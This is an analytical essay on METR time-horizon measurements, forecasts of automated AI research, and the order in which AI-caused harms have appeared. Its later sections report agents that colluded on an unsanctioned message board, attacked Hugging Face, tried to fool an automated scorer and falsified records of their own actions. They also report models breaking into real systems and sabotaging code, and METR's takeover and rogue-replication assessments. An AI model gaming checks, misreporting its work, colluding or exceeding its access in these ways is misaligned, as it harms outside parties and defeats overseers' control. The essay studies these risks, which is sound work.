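*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Ramez Naam (2026), treated the gap as much more important. It argued that benchmarks favour clearly defined tasks because a machine has to score them, and that forecasters who extend METR's trend therefore expect far too much. For the best models of 1 September, Naam put the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That was 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times his central estimate for Google's, which he based on figures that Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon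 model. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When he matched the models on both sides of the comparison, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. The ratios against *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, were 111 and 114.

Naam's 12 minutes are close to the 16 in the table above, so his reading of OpenAI's data looks reasonable. His 26.7-hour figure is less reliable because it was reconstructed from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rather than measured by METR. The reconstruction extends the relation between that index and METR's horizons well past the point where METR's own tests stop being reliable. METR reported an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for the early Mythos Preview, about 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI. That is still a big gap, but much smaller than the factor of 133 between 26.7 hours and 12 minutes.

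The size of the gap also depends on the choice of 80% reliability; at 50%, it is about sevenfold. The ratio grows as the required reliability rises because the curve for workplace tasks is flatter, so a critic and a defender of METR can both quote accurate numbers that differ by a factor of two or more. For an employer who wants to let an agent work unsupervised, 80% is the better guide, though even that may be too lenient.

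Naam lists three replies to his argument. One is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure, and the 3.1-hour figure supports this. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam has little data from Anthropic, and he complains that the company made METR redact the most compelling evidence from a study of how much AI speeds up its research. But a lead by Anthropic can't explain the whole gap, because the gap also appears within OpenAI. GPT-5.4, which METR tested in April, had an 80% horizon of 54 minutes on METR's suite, more than four times as long as Naam's estimate for the newer agents that OpenAI's staff were using in October.

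The remaining reply is that some workplace tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in a system it can't reach, or to get an improvement from an idea that doesn't work. People have completed most of METR's tasks. Suppose a fifth of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible. A perfect agent would then succeed at most 80% of the time, and an 80% horizon would mainly measure how many impossible requests people make. Removing these tasks would raise October's success rates to 58% and 44%, the 50% horizon from 2.2 hours to 4.1, and the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 44. Impossible tasks would also help explain why the curve is so flat, since agents fail them whatever their length. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real share, and a fifth may be too high.

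OpenAI also has no human success rate to compare with. METR's contractors failed in nearly half of their attempts at its longer tasks, so an agent that finishes 46% of three-hour tasks may be closer to an ordinary employee than it appears.

### Other reasons for the gap

Errors in METR's human times can't explain the whole gap. Dividing the 16 hours by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 would still leave a horizon of 7 hours, three times the OpenAI figure. METR also ignores people's failed attempts, and counting them would raise its horizons by 28% to 47%, widening the gap.

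The two horizons could describe nearly the same ability, with most of the gap between them coming from how well the people used for comparison know the project. METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows it, that researcher would get much more done in an hour. METR's own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors on METR's code. If the same ratio held at OpenAI, a task that takes 2.2 hours there would take an outsider 11 to 40 hours, a range that includes METR's 16. The ratio comes from a few problems in one organisation's code, so it may not apply at OpenAI.

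This would be a reason to distrust the hours on METR's graph as a guide to office work, as Naam does, but not to think that agents learn poorly from slow feedback. An agent that knows too little about a project needs better notes, access to old discussions, or a way to learn on the job. Byrnes raised the last of these as a concern about original research.

Messiness could also be enough to explain the gap between METR's and OpenAI's results. METR's curve puts the early Mythos Preview's success rate on a 2.8-hour task at about 81%, which is 35 percentage points above what OpenAI reported for tasks of that length. If each extra point of messiness lowers the success rate by eight percentage points, as METR found, then work a little over four points messier than METR's average would account for the whole gap. Writing a good research paper is at least about six points messier than that average.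 However, the eight-point figure comes from older models, and unclear feedback is only one part of messiness.

The effect of stricter standards is harder to quantify. METR's programs accept work that passes the tests, while a researcher has to keep working with the code afterwards. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. This fits the drop METR saw when it graded work as a whole. Of these causes, stricter standards are the most closely tied to feedback in training, because a model rewarded for passing tests learns to pass them, and its score doesn't depend on whether a colleague can still maintain the code six months later.

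## 2025 and 2026: forecasts of month-long and year-long work

If AI systems' time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, simple arithmetic gives the date when they will be able to do a month's work. A forecaster needs a starting horizon, a target and a doubling time:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ starting horizon).

The logarithm counts how many times the horizon has to double. The usual target is 167 hours, a working month. The AI Futures Project notes that METR chose it partly because new employees take about a month to learn enough about a company to become useful. An AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn that much too.

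### Two starting points and two speeds

In spring 2026 an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's tasks. A working month is 10.4 times as long, so the horizon would have to double 3.4 times to reach it. That would take 12 months at the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, or 24 months at METR's original doubling time of seven months.

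The other starting point is a horizon of about 2.2 hours, which OpenAI's figures imply for its own researchers' tasks in October 2026. A month's work is 6.2 doublings from there.

| Starting horizon | Target | Doublings | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, spring 2026 | One month | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 16 hours, spring 2026 | One year | 7.0 | 25 months | 49 months |
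| 2.2 hours, October 2026 | One month | 6.2 | 22 months | 44 months |
| 2.2 hours, October 2026 | One year | 9.8 | 35 months | 69 months |

The choice between benchmark and workplace tasks affects the forecast for month-long work at least as much as the slope of METR's graph. With the shorter doubling time, switching from METR's tasks to OpenAI's delays month-long work from spring 2027 to about September 2028. Keeping METR's tasks and switching to the longer doubling time delays it only to spring 2028. An error of a given size matters more in the doubling time, because doubling it doubles the wait, whereas halving the starting horizon adds only one doubling. But the two starting horizons differ by a factor of seven, and the two doubling times by only a factor of two.

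The workplace horizon also had its own doubling time of about five months, which would put month-long work in spring 2029.

All these dates are for a 50% chance of success. At 80%, the starting horizons are 3.1 hours on METR's tasks and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The wait for month-long work at the faster speed then grows to 21 months for METR's tasks and 33 months at OpenAI. Even 33 months is optimistic for the workplace agents, because their 80% horizon hardly grew between March and October.

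### Why growth might be faster than exponential

If AI systems are acquiring general skills such as planning and regrouping after a failure, which the AI Futures Project calls meta-skills, each doubling in the length of tasks they can complete should require fewer new skills than the last and so take less time. The group's example is Mark Zuckerberg, who built Facebook over twenty years by working on one stage at a time, such as programming the site, raising money or hiring people.

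Daniel Kokotajlo suggested in March 2025 that each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, then n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months.

If the first doubling takes T = 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon grows from 16 hours to one month in 11 months and to one year in 19. With a constant doubling time, it would take 12 and 25 months. Even infinitely many of these shrinking doublings would take only 10T in total, so the projected horizon becomes infinite after 36 months, or after 72 if each doubling takes 5% less time.

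Over the first three doublings, these two curves and the plain exponential differ by only about a month, far too little to detect in METR's data. A forecaster therefore has to guess the speed-up per doubling, which determines whether the horizon becomes infinite in 2029, in 2032 or never. Thomas Kwa said METR left such a curve out of its paper because it had no good way to choose between a speed-up of 10% and one of 20%.

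Kokotajlo also thought that the trend had to bend upwards eventually, because an AI that could reliably do ten-year tasks would surely not need four more doublings before it could do 160-year ones. When others challenged this, he conceded that it depends on how "horizon" is defined. If it means the length of task up to which AI does as well as people, it must jump to infinity once AI matches people at everything. But it could grow smoothly forever if it means the length of task that an AI can finish, as in METR's measurements.

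Ajeya Cotra, who had joined METR since her 2020 forecast, gave a different reason in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, which is that long tasks are easier to divide than short ones. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each action depends on the last. Even a browser game that takes a day is awkward to split, since the game logic affects the graphics and the controls. In a month's work on an online shop, though, one person can build the checkout while another builds the stock system. Cotra suspected that many projects lasting months are "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". In an extreme version of her argument, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep a project of any size moving, with some acting as managers.

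She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who can't see the whole might itself take two months. An agent would then still need a two-month horizon to manage the project. Reaching that horizon takes 1.6 fewer doublings than reaching a six-month one, which saves about six months at the faster speed. That is useful, but it falls far short of letting agents complete projects of unlimited length.

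### Why growth might slow down

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes much of the recent speed of progress to a temporary opportunity to scale up reinforcement learning. Until 2024 developers used little of their computing power for it, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total computing budget. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the budget, a company can multiply its share by 30 just by moving computing power from other training. Tripling it again would take almost the entire budget, and any further growth would depend on buying more chips.

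The post predicted that the doubling time would lengthen from about 3.5 months to seven during 2026 or 2027. Two years at the faster rate would still leave models with horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have had. The slowdown had not appeared in METR's results by November 2026, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, though the forecast also covers 2027. One reader had noticed that 80% horizons were growing more slowly after o3, which was consistent with the post's argument. But the early Mythos Preview then reached an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, compared with 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6.

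Growth could also slow because longer tasks demand new abilities. Written instructions can contain nearly everything a worker needs for a two-hour task. But a person who runs part of a company for a year has to learn about its customers, its old decisions and its staff, and much of that isn't written down. Such a job also includes choices that are hard to practise. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing which line of research to pursue.

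Very long tasks may also be harder than their length implies, because METR takes its human times only from people who succeeded. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in about seven years, but most mathematicians would not have managed it in seventy. If tasks that few people can complete become more common as projects get longer, the horizon will grow more slowly even if ability grows steadily.

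These arguments can all be right about tasks of different lengths. General skills and work that is easy to split up may help most with projects that resemble familiar software work, while missing abilities may hold agents back in research or management. METR's data so far show a faster trend since 2024 than before. Either a one-time boost from reinforcement learning or the start of a curve that keeps getting steeper would produce that pattern.

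### METR's range and *AI 2027*

METR's March 2025 paper projected a one-month horizon by about 2030 if the trend since 2019 continued, or by 2027 if the faster but less certain trend since 2024 did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour at the time. After a year, the longer trend, which doubled every seven months, would have raised that to a little over three hours, and the recent trend, which doubled every four months, would have raised it to eight. The early Mythos Preview, about a year later, reached at least 16 hours, so the 2027 date looks more likely so far for the kind of task that METR tests.

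In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario based partly on the same graph. It forecast a "superhuman coder", an AI that programs at least as well as the best people. The group asked specialists and experienced forecasters how fast horizons were growing, whether growth would accelerate, and what horizon such a coder would need. It then ran simulations that drew from the whole range of answers.

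The required horizon was the hardest to agree on. One expert's central estimate was six weeks, with an 80% range from 16 hours to two working years. Eli Lifland, the group's own forecaster, gave a range that extended to 1,200 years because he was unsure how well METR's tasks represent real work. He thought an AI might need an enormous horizon on METR's scale before it could do a few months of real work. Moving the target from one month to 1,200 years adds almost 14 doublings, which take four years at the faster speed and eight at the slower one.

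The title came from the single most likely year. The median dates were October 2027 for Nikola Jurkovic of METR, December 2028 for Lifland, and January 2032 for the company FutureSearch. The group later changed its dates several times, and some of the new dates were for different milestones. One milestone was the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

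| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

In January 2026, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported Kokotajlo's view that progress was "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. Three months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, he and Lifland moved their forecast dates earlier. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four because of newer models and METR's revised tasks. He was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

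His forecast relied on growth getting faster. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes is 10.7 doublings short of a year's work. By a rough calculation, if each doubling took four months, the horizon would reach a year's work in September 2029, more than a year after his median date.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year, which implied a little under 20 hours by December. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent trend was faster, and gave a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40.

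Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. One more doubling would bring the horizon to Cotra's median, but the recent pace implied two or three in the next ten months. By early March she had abandoned the forecast and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, though she doubted that METR could build tasks to measure it. Her error was mostly in the doubling time, which affects the calculation more than any other input.

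Cotra had also given a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research and development by the end of 2026. After Opus 4.6, she still thought that was about right. She expected full automation to be much more likely in the following three to five years, because agents seemed to lack research judgement and creativity. In early December, people at OpenAI and Anthropic were still directing the research.

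### The November update

The AI Futures Project had already begun to consider measures other than time horizons. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knew which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They preferred to extrapolate a measure of how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

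METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. *METR Time Horizons* had forecast a twofold speed-up only when models reached six-month horizons, in early 2028.

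Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They defined this as a system that would lead a company to prefer relying on AI alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. They used several methods to reach these dates, and calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

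| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growing share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra productivity gained from each rise in benchmark scores | July or December 2027 |
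| Use a simple model of AI improving itself through software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's main model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Several of these methods rely on information from the same company, Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Polls of Anthropic staff put the individual speed-up as high as twelvefold, but METR considered this very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's estimate depends on an index of easily checked tasks, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Outsiders also have to trust METR's judgement because of Anthropic's redactions.

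Under even the most aggressive version of the group's August model, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4% chance. A result that surprising is a reason to doubt both the model and the estimate, and Lifland and colleagues do look for faults in the model. At the low end of METR's range, AI would be speeding up progress only about 1.2-fold. When the forecasters kept only runs in which the speed-up had been 1.2-fold in May and 1.7-fold in November, the date moved later than February, since fewer of those runs had such rapid growth.

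In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. But he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless there was a deliberate slowdown. He also reported that Paul Christiano now expected very rapid progress soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

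### From benchmark tasks to whole jobs

METR's dates and Cotra's 24 hours are forecasts about benchmark tasks, and progress so far has been at the fast end of those forecasts or faster. The forecasts for the automated coder and the superhuman researcher are about whole jobs, and their dates haven't arrived. Progress on benchmark tasks is limited evidence for the forecasts about jobs. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that people were wrongly treating METR's trend as a forecast of AI able to replace most workers within five years. A job's goals can also change along the way, as Lee points out, so an employee who could finish every assigned task might still do the job badly.

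Anthropic's faster progress suggests that better agents make a whole research organisation more productive, which is one piece of evidence linking performance on tasks to performance in jobs. But Anthropic's staff told METR that research still advanced mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous work, so a company could double its pace with excellent AI assistants and still need its researchers.

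In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the simplest version of the loop, each advance would lead to another only 10% to 20% as large, and the series would add up to 1.11 to 1.25 times the original advance. This is a stronger objection to an explosion after AI replaces researchers than to the 2027 date, because the first method in the table of forecasts continues the recent pace with no further acceleration from AI.

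OpenAI's success rates are more directly relevant, since they come from work that researchers wanted done. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. If the workplace horizon of 2.2 hours keeps doubling every five months, it will reach about 15 hours by the end of 2027 and 23 hours by March 2028. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach 33 and 58 hours on those dates. Agents would then succeed about half the time on jobs that take between two working days and a week and a half. They could replace researchers by then only if progress became much faster than either rate, if research split into short pieces much better than most people expect, or if the workplace figures greatly understate what agents can do, for example because many of the requests are impossible.

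## 2019 to 2026: which harms were predicted first and which came first

If AI systems master short tasks with quick feedback before they can run long projects, harms made up of short tasks should also come first. How well a harm tolerates failure affects the order at least as much as task length does.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of breaking into any one company. If it tries 30 companies and the results are independent, its chance of getting into at least one is

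1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96%.

Now suppose the agent is inside one company and has to go unnoticed for 30 days. If it has a 90% chance of escaping notice each day, its chance of lasting the month is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Staying hidden therefore takes much higher reliability than breaking in, where an agent that usually fails can still be dangerous if it tries many companies.

Length, feedback and tolerance of failure together give a rough order, from earliest to latest. The entries are judgements.

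| Harm | Time a person would need | When it becomes clear that a step worked | Cost of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent messages | Minutes | When the victim replies or pays | Almost none |
| Finding flaws in software | Hours to weeks | Within minutes, in a test | Almost none |
| Break-ins with several stages | Days to weeks | At the end of each stage | The victim may notice |
| Self-sustaining copies, large-scale sabotage, seizing power | Months or more | Often only at the end | Discovery may end the whole attempt |

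### What Christiano expected in 2019

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano predicted that AI would first widen the gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and how well they can pursue goals that aren't. For example, a campaign can learn by trial and error which messages win votes, but voters can't learn that way whether a candidate would create the kind of society they want. Christiano expected companies to raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces to reduce complaints by hiding their own failures. He thought people would correct the measures for a while, until the systems became too complex for them to follow.

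He expected a more violent danger later, from systems that seek influence. These systems would at first make themselves useful and look harmless, and would stop cooperating only when society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together.

The slow harm in this account could build up over years even if each system only did tasks that take minutes, such as choosing which message to show a customer. It would barely appear in a list of break-ins and accidents. Christiano also thought that people who were good at stopping small failures might never see a medium-sized one before the catastrophe. That is plausible, but it makes his predicted order of harms harder to refute, because a missing step could mean either that the prediction was wrong or that the precautions worked.

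### A spying campaign with people in charge

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its model Claude to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

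Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack and deciding what to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes. In these examples, a person worked about one minute for every 25 minutes that Claude worked.

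The operation divided labour much as the large software projects did. A harness split the work into short technical jobs, tracked progress over several days and collected the results, while people made the most consequential decisions. In attacks Anthropic had described only a few months earlier, people directed the work throughout.

Claude also made mistakes that a reliable long-horizon agent must avoid. It claimed to have login details that turned out not to work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its claims, which slowed them down but didn't stop them, because a false claim about one target did little to hinder their attacks on the others.

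The campaign fits the predicted order, since people still did the work that required long-term judgement. But the evidence comes only from Anthropic, which could see just the attackers' use of its own model. Anthropic had measured cyber capabilities doubling in six months, and wrote that the speed with which attackers used them at scale still stood out.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from general release. Thezvi's *Claude Mythos* says the model could have given attackers previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic offered the model to a limited set of partners so that they could repair their software first. This development is harder to fit into the table, which puts finding flaws before multi-stage break-ins. AI helped with the break-ins in 2025 but reached this level of flaw-finding only in 2026.

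The likely reason is that the spying campaign relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools, whereas finding a new flaw in heavily tested software takes rare expertise. AI systems could find simpler flaws earlier. Length, feedback and tolerance of failure alone don't determine the order, because a short, checkable step can still be very difficult.

### Agents that entered real systems on their own

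In the best-documented case of 2026, AI agents attacked a real company without being told to. In July, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into a practice program and submit a hidden answer. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

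Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes a multi-day hack that the agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), the agents had a general way to cheat on the exercises within four hours. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, so they spent days trying to fool it. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer.

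The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, though those the investigators saw were small, easily noticed tests. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had caught cheating in its own tests, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, and an unreleased model accounted for most of the rest.

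This is a small version of what the table puts last, a long, partly hidden effort against the developer's wishes. No single agent needed a long horizon for it. The agents' runs ended, but their projects continued because other agents could read what they had left on the message board. The board served the same purpose as the progress notes of the agents that wrote Carlini's compiler, but these agents had set it up themselves. Some risked failing their own exercise to get information for the group.

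*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) gives Cotra's personal view of the incident. Compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, in which single agents edited a test or looked up an answer, the attack felt to her "more than 50% of the way" to AI systems taking over, starting with the company that built them. She expected that within another six months, leading agents would probably be able to set up and maintain a hidden group of agents inside an AI company.

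Her percentage is an impression, and nobody has a scale to check it against. One reader suggested a simpler description, in which the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task and found that communicating and hiding information helped. The evidence about their motives supports that reading. It is only partly reassuring, because Cotra's point was that agents focused on fooling a program could easily have focused on fooling people. Petty cheating still came before collective cheating in this case, but only by a matter of months.

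The investigators' data cover only 7 to 13 July. OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training from May, and that the intrusion into its own systems continued after 13 July.

Other companies had smaller cases. Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic also sent Congress a letter blaming the faulty setup rather than misaligned goals, but later walked back that explanation, as thezvi recounts in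 *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

Break-ins directed by people therefore came before break-ins that agents began on their own, as predicted. But all of these companies were testing their models' hacking skills, so it isn't surprising that the accidents involved hacking. Smaller forms of other harms predicted to come late have also appeared. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies of leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Sabotaging one piece of code may take minutes, but weakening a company's safety work for months without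 being discovered would be a far longer project, so different kinds of sabotage belong at different points in the order.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Cheating spread quickly among the Hugging Face agents. One agent started the main message board after concluding that it couldn't solve its exercise legitimately. Greenblatt reports that more than 50 agents had posted there within a few hours of its first message. After one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, hundreds of others were using the same method within hours.

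A developer who tests agents one at a time could miss how cheating spreads between them. Suppose 1% of agents would cheat when working alone. In a group of 1,200, the developer would expect 12 to cheat. If each of those 12 shares its method and a different 20 agents copy it, 252 agents cheat.

Each agent in such a group makes only a short decision, whether to copy another agent's cheat, and nobody has to plan the result. A group can therefore develop a harmful pattern of behaviour well before any member could carry out a long plan. One incident is too little evidence to tell how often this happens.

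### Accidents or the pursuit of a goal

Late harms such as seizing power require a system to keep pursuing the same goal for a long time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models fail in that consistent way or more at random. They gave a model each question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures the mistakes the model makes consistently, and variance measures how much its answers change from run to run. The researchers called variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". If a coding task has a single test, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the model fails every time, all of its error is bias and its incoherence is zero. If it fails half the time, its error is 0.5, with 0.25 from bias and 0.25 from variance, so its incoherence is 50%.

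Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their failures became. This is partly because models think longer about hard questions, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Longer runs were substantially more incoherent than shorter ones, even though their accuracy was similar.

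Larger models were not always more coherent. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent ones on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. In a separate toy experiment, models were trained to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a curve. As the models grew, they improved faster at identifying the lowest point than at moving towards it steadily.

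Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Averaging many of a model's answers removes much of their randomness, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again. If Hägele and colleagues are right, the last harms in the order are further away than a time horizon alone suggests, because an agent would have to become more consistent as well as more capable.

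Their measure is limited evidence about goals. A model that lacks a skill may fail the same way every time, which counts as bias even though no goal is involved. They also chose tasks with well-specified targets, and they worry that consistent errors would become the main kind where developers reward the wrong thing.

The Hugging Face attack looks like that exception. Hundreds of agents kept pursuing the same unwanted goal of getting credit for answers they hadn't earned. The agents' mistake about the scorer and Anthropic's string of reckless but unconcealed break-ins were more like accidents. The experiments used models from 2025, and nobody has repeated them with teams of agents, so they don't settle how systems like those in these incidents will usually fail.

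### From time horizons to catastrophic risk

METR has used time horizons to judge whether a model could contribute to an AI takeover. It looks for two abilities that would make a takeover much more plausible: speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold, and rogue replication, in which AI systems evade shutdown and acquire and keep the resources they need to run without people. If a model has neither, METR considers the risk of takeover likely to be low.

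When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it concluded that another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5 was very unlikely to produce either ability. It went through the reasoning again that November in METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2025):

1. METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, in line with the trend.
2. It projected the trend forward six months on pessimistic assumptions, including that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days before the release. The upper estimate was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR adopted 20 hours as a safe upper bound.
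3. It compared that bound with what each kind of harm would require.

A tenfold speed-up would require automating almost all of engineering. If people still spend a tenth of their old working time reading and correcting the AI's code, they can't work more than ten times as fast, even if the AI writes the code instantly. METR thought reviewing would take more than a tenth of that time in at least some areas. Rogue replication would require an agent to keep its money and computers while police and fraud investigators looked for it, and a 20-hour horizon at 50% reliability seemed far too short for that.

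METR also treated the horizon as an upper limit on practical ability. Agents that solved hour-long programming problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a 50% horizon of 5.7 hours, well inside the bound. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also reports this estimate. It is far less than tenfold, although it measures progress in the models and not how fast the researchers work.

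The weakness in the reasoning was what it left out. The Hugging Face attack came about two months after the six-month period ended and required neither a tenfold speed-up nor self-sustaining copies. METR had warned that AI systems might contribute to a takeover in other ways, such as sabotaging AI companies from within, but had excluded that danger from the assessment.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part, had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it highly robust, and expected that to change substantially within months. The Hugging Face agents partly fit this definition because they were cooperating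 without permission, but they did so inside runs that OpenAI had started.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk of misaligned actions by Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that rating partly on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

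METR's reviewers agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. In November, METR agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

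This supports the order of harms, since the late ones still appeared to be beyond the models' abilities. But that limit provides safety only until models improve enough to pass it, while good safeguards might keep working as models improve. METR's measured horizons were growing tenfold a year.

### Attackers who can afford to fail

METR's argument from low reliability is strong for rogue replication, where one mistake can be fatal, but weak for attackers who can try many targets. The curve implied by METR's two figures for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would put the model's success rate on 24-hour tasks at about 14%, and its 10% horizon at about 39 hours, or 14 times its 50% horizon. Against 30 independent targets as difficult as those 24-hour tasks, it would succeed about four times on average and have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

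These numbers are illustrative. METR's suite had almost no tasks that long, and the model and an earlier version of it failed all ten attempts at two tasks of more than 20 hours. Real targets are also defended, and an agent's weaknesses may make it fail against every target. But a 50% horizon of under three hours doesn't rule out a successful day-long attack, and the 10% horizon matters more to anyone defending a computer system.

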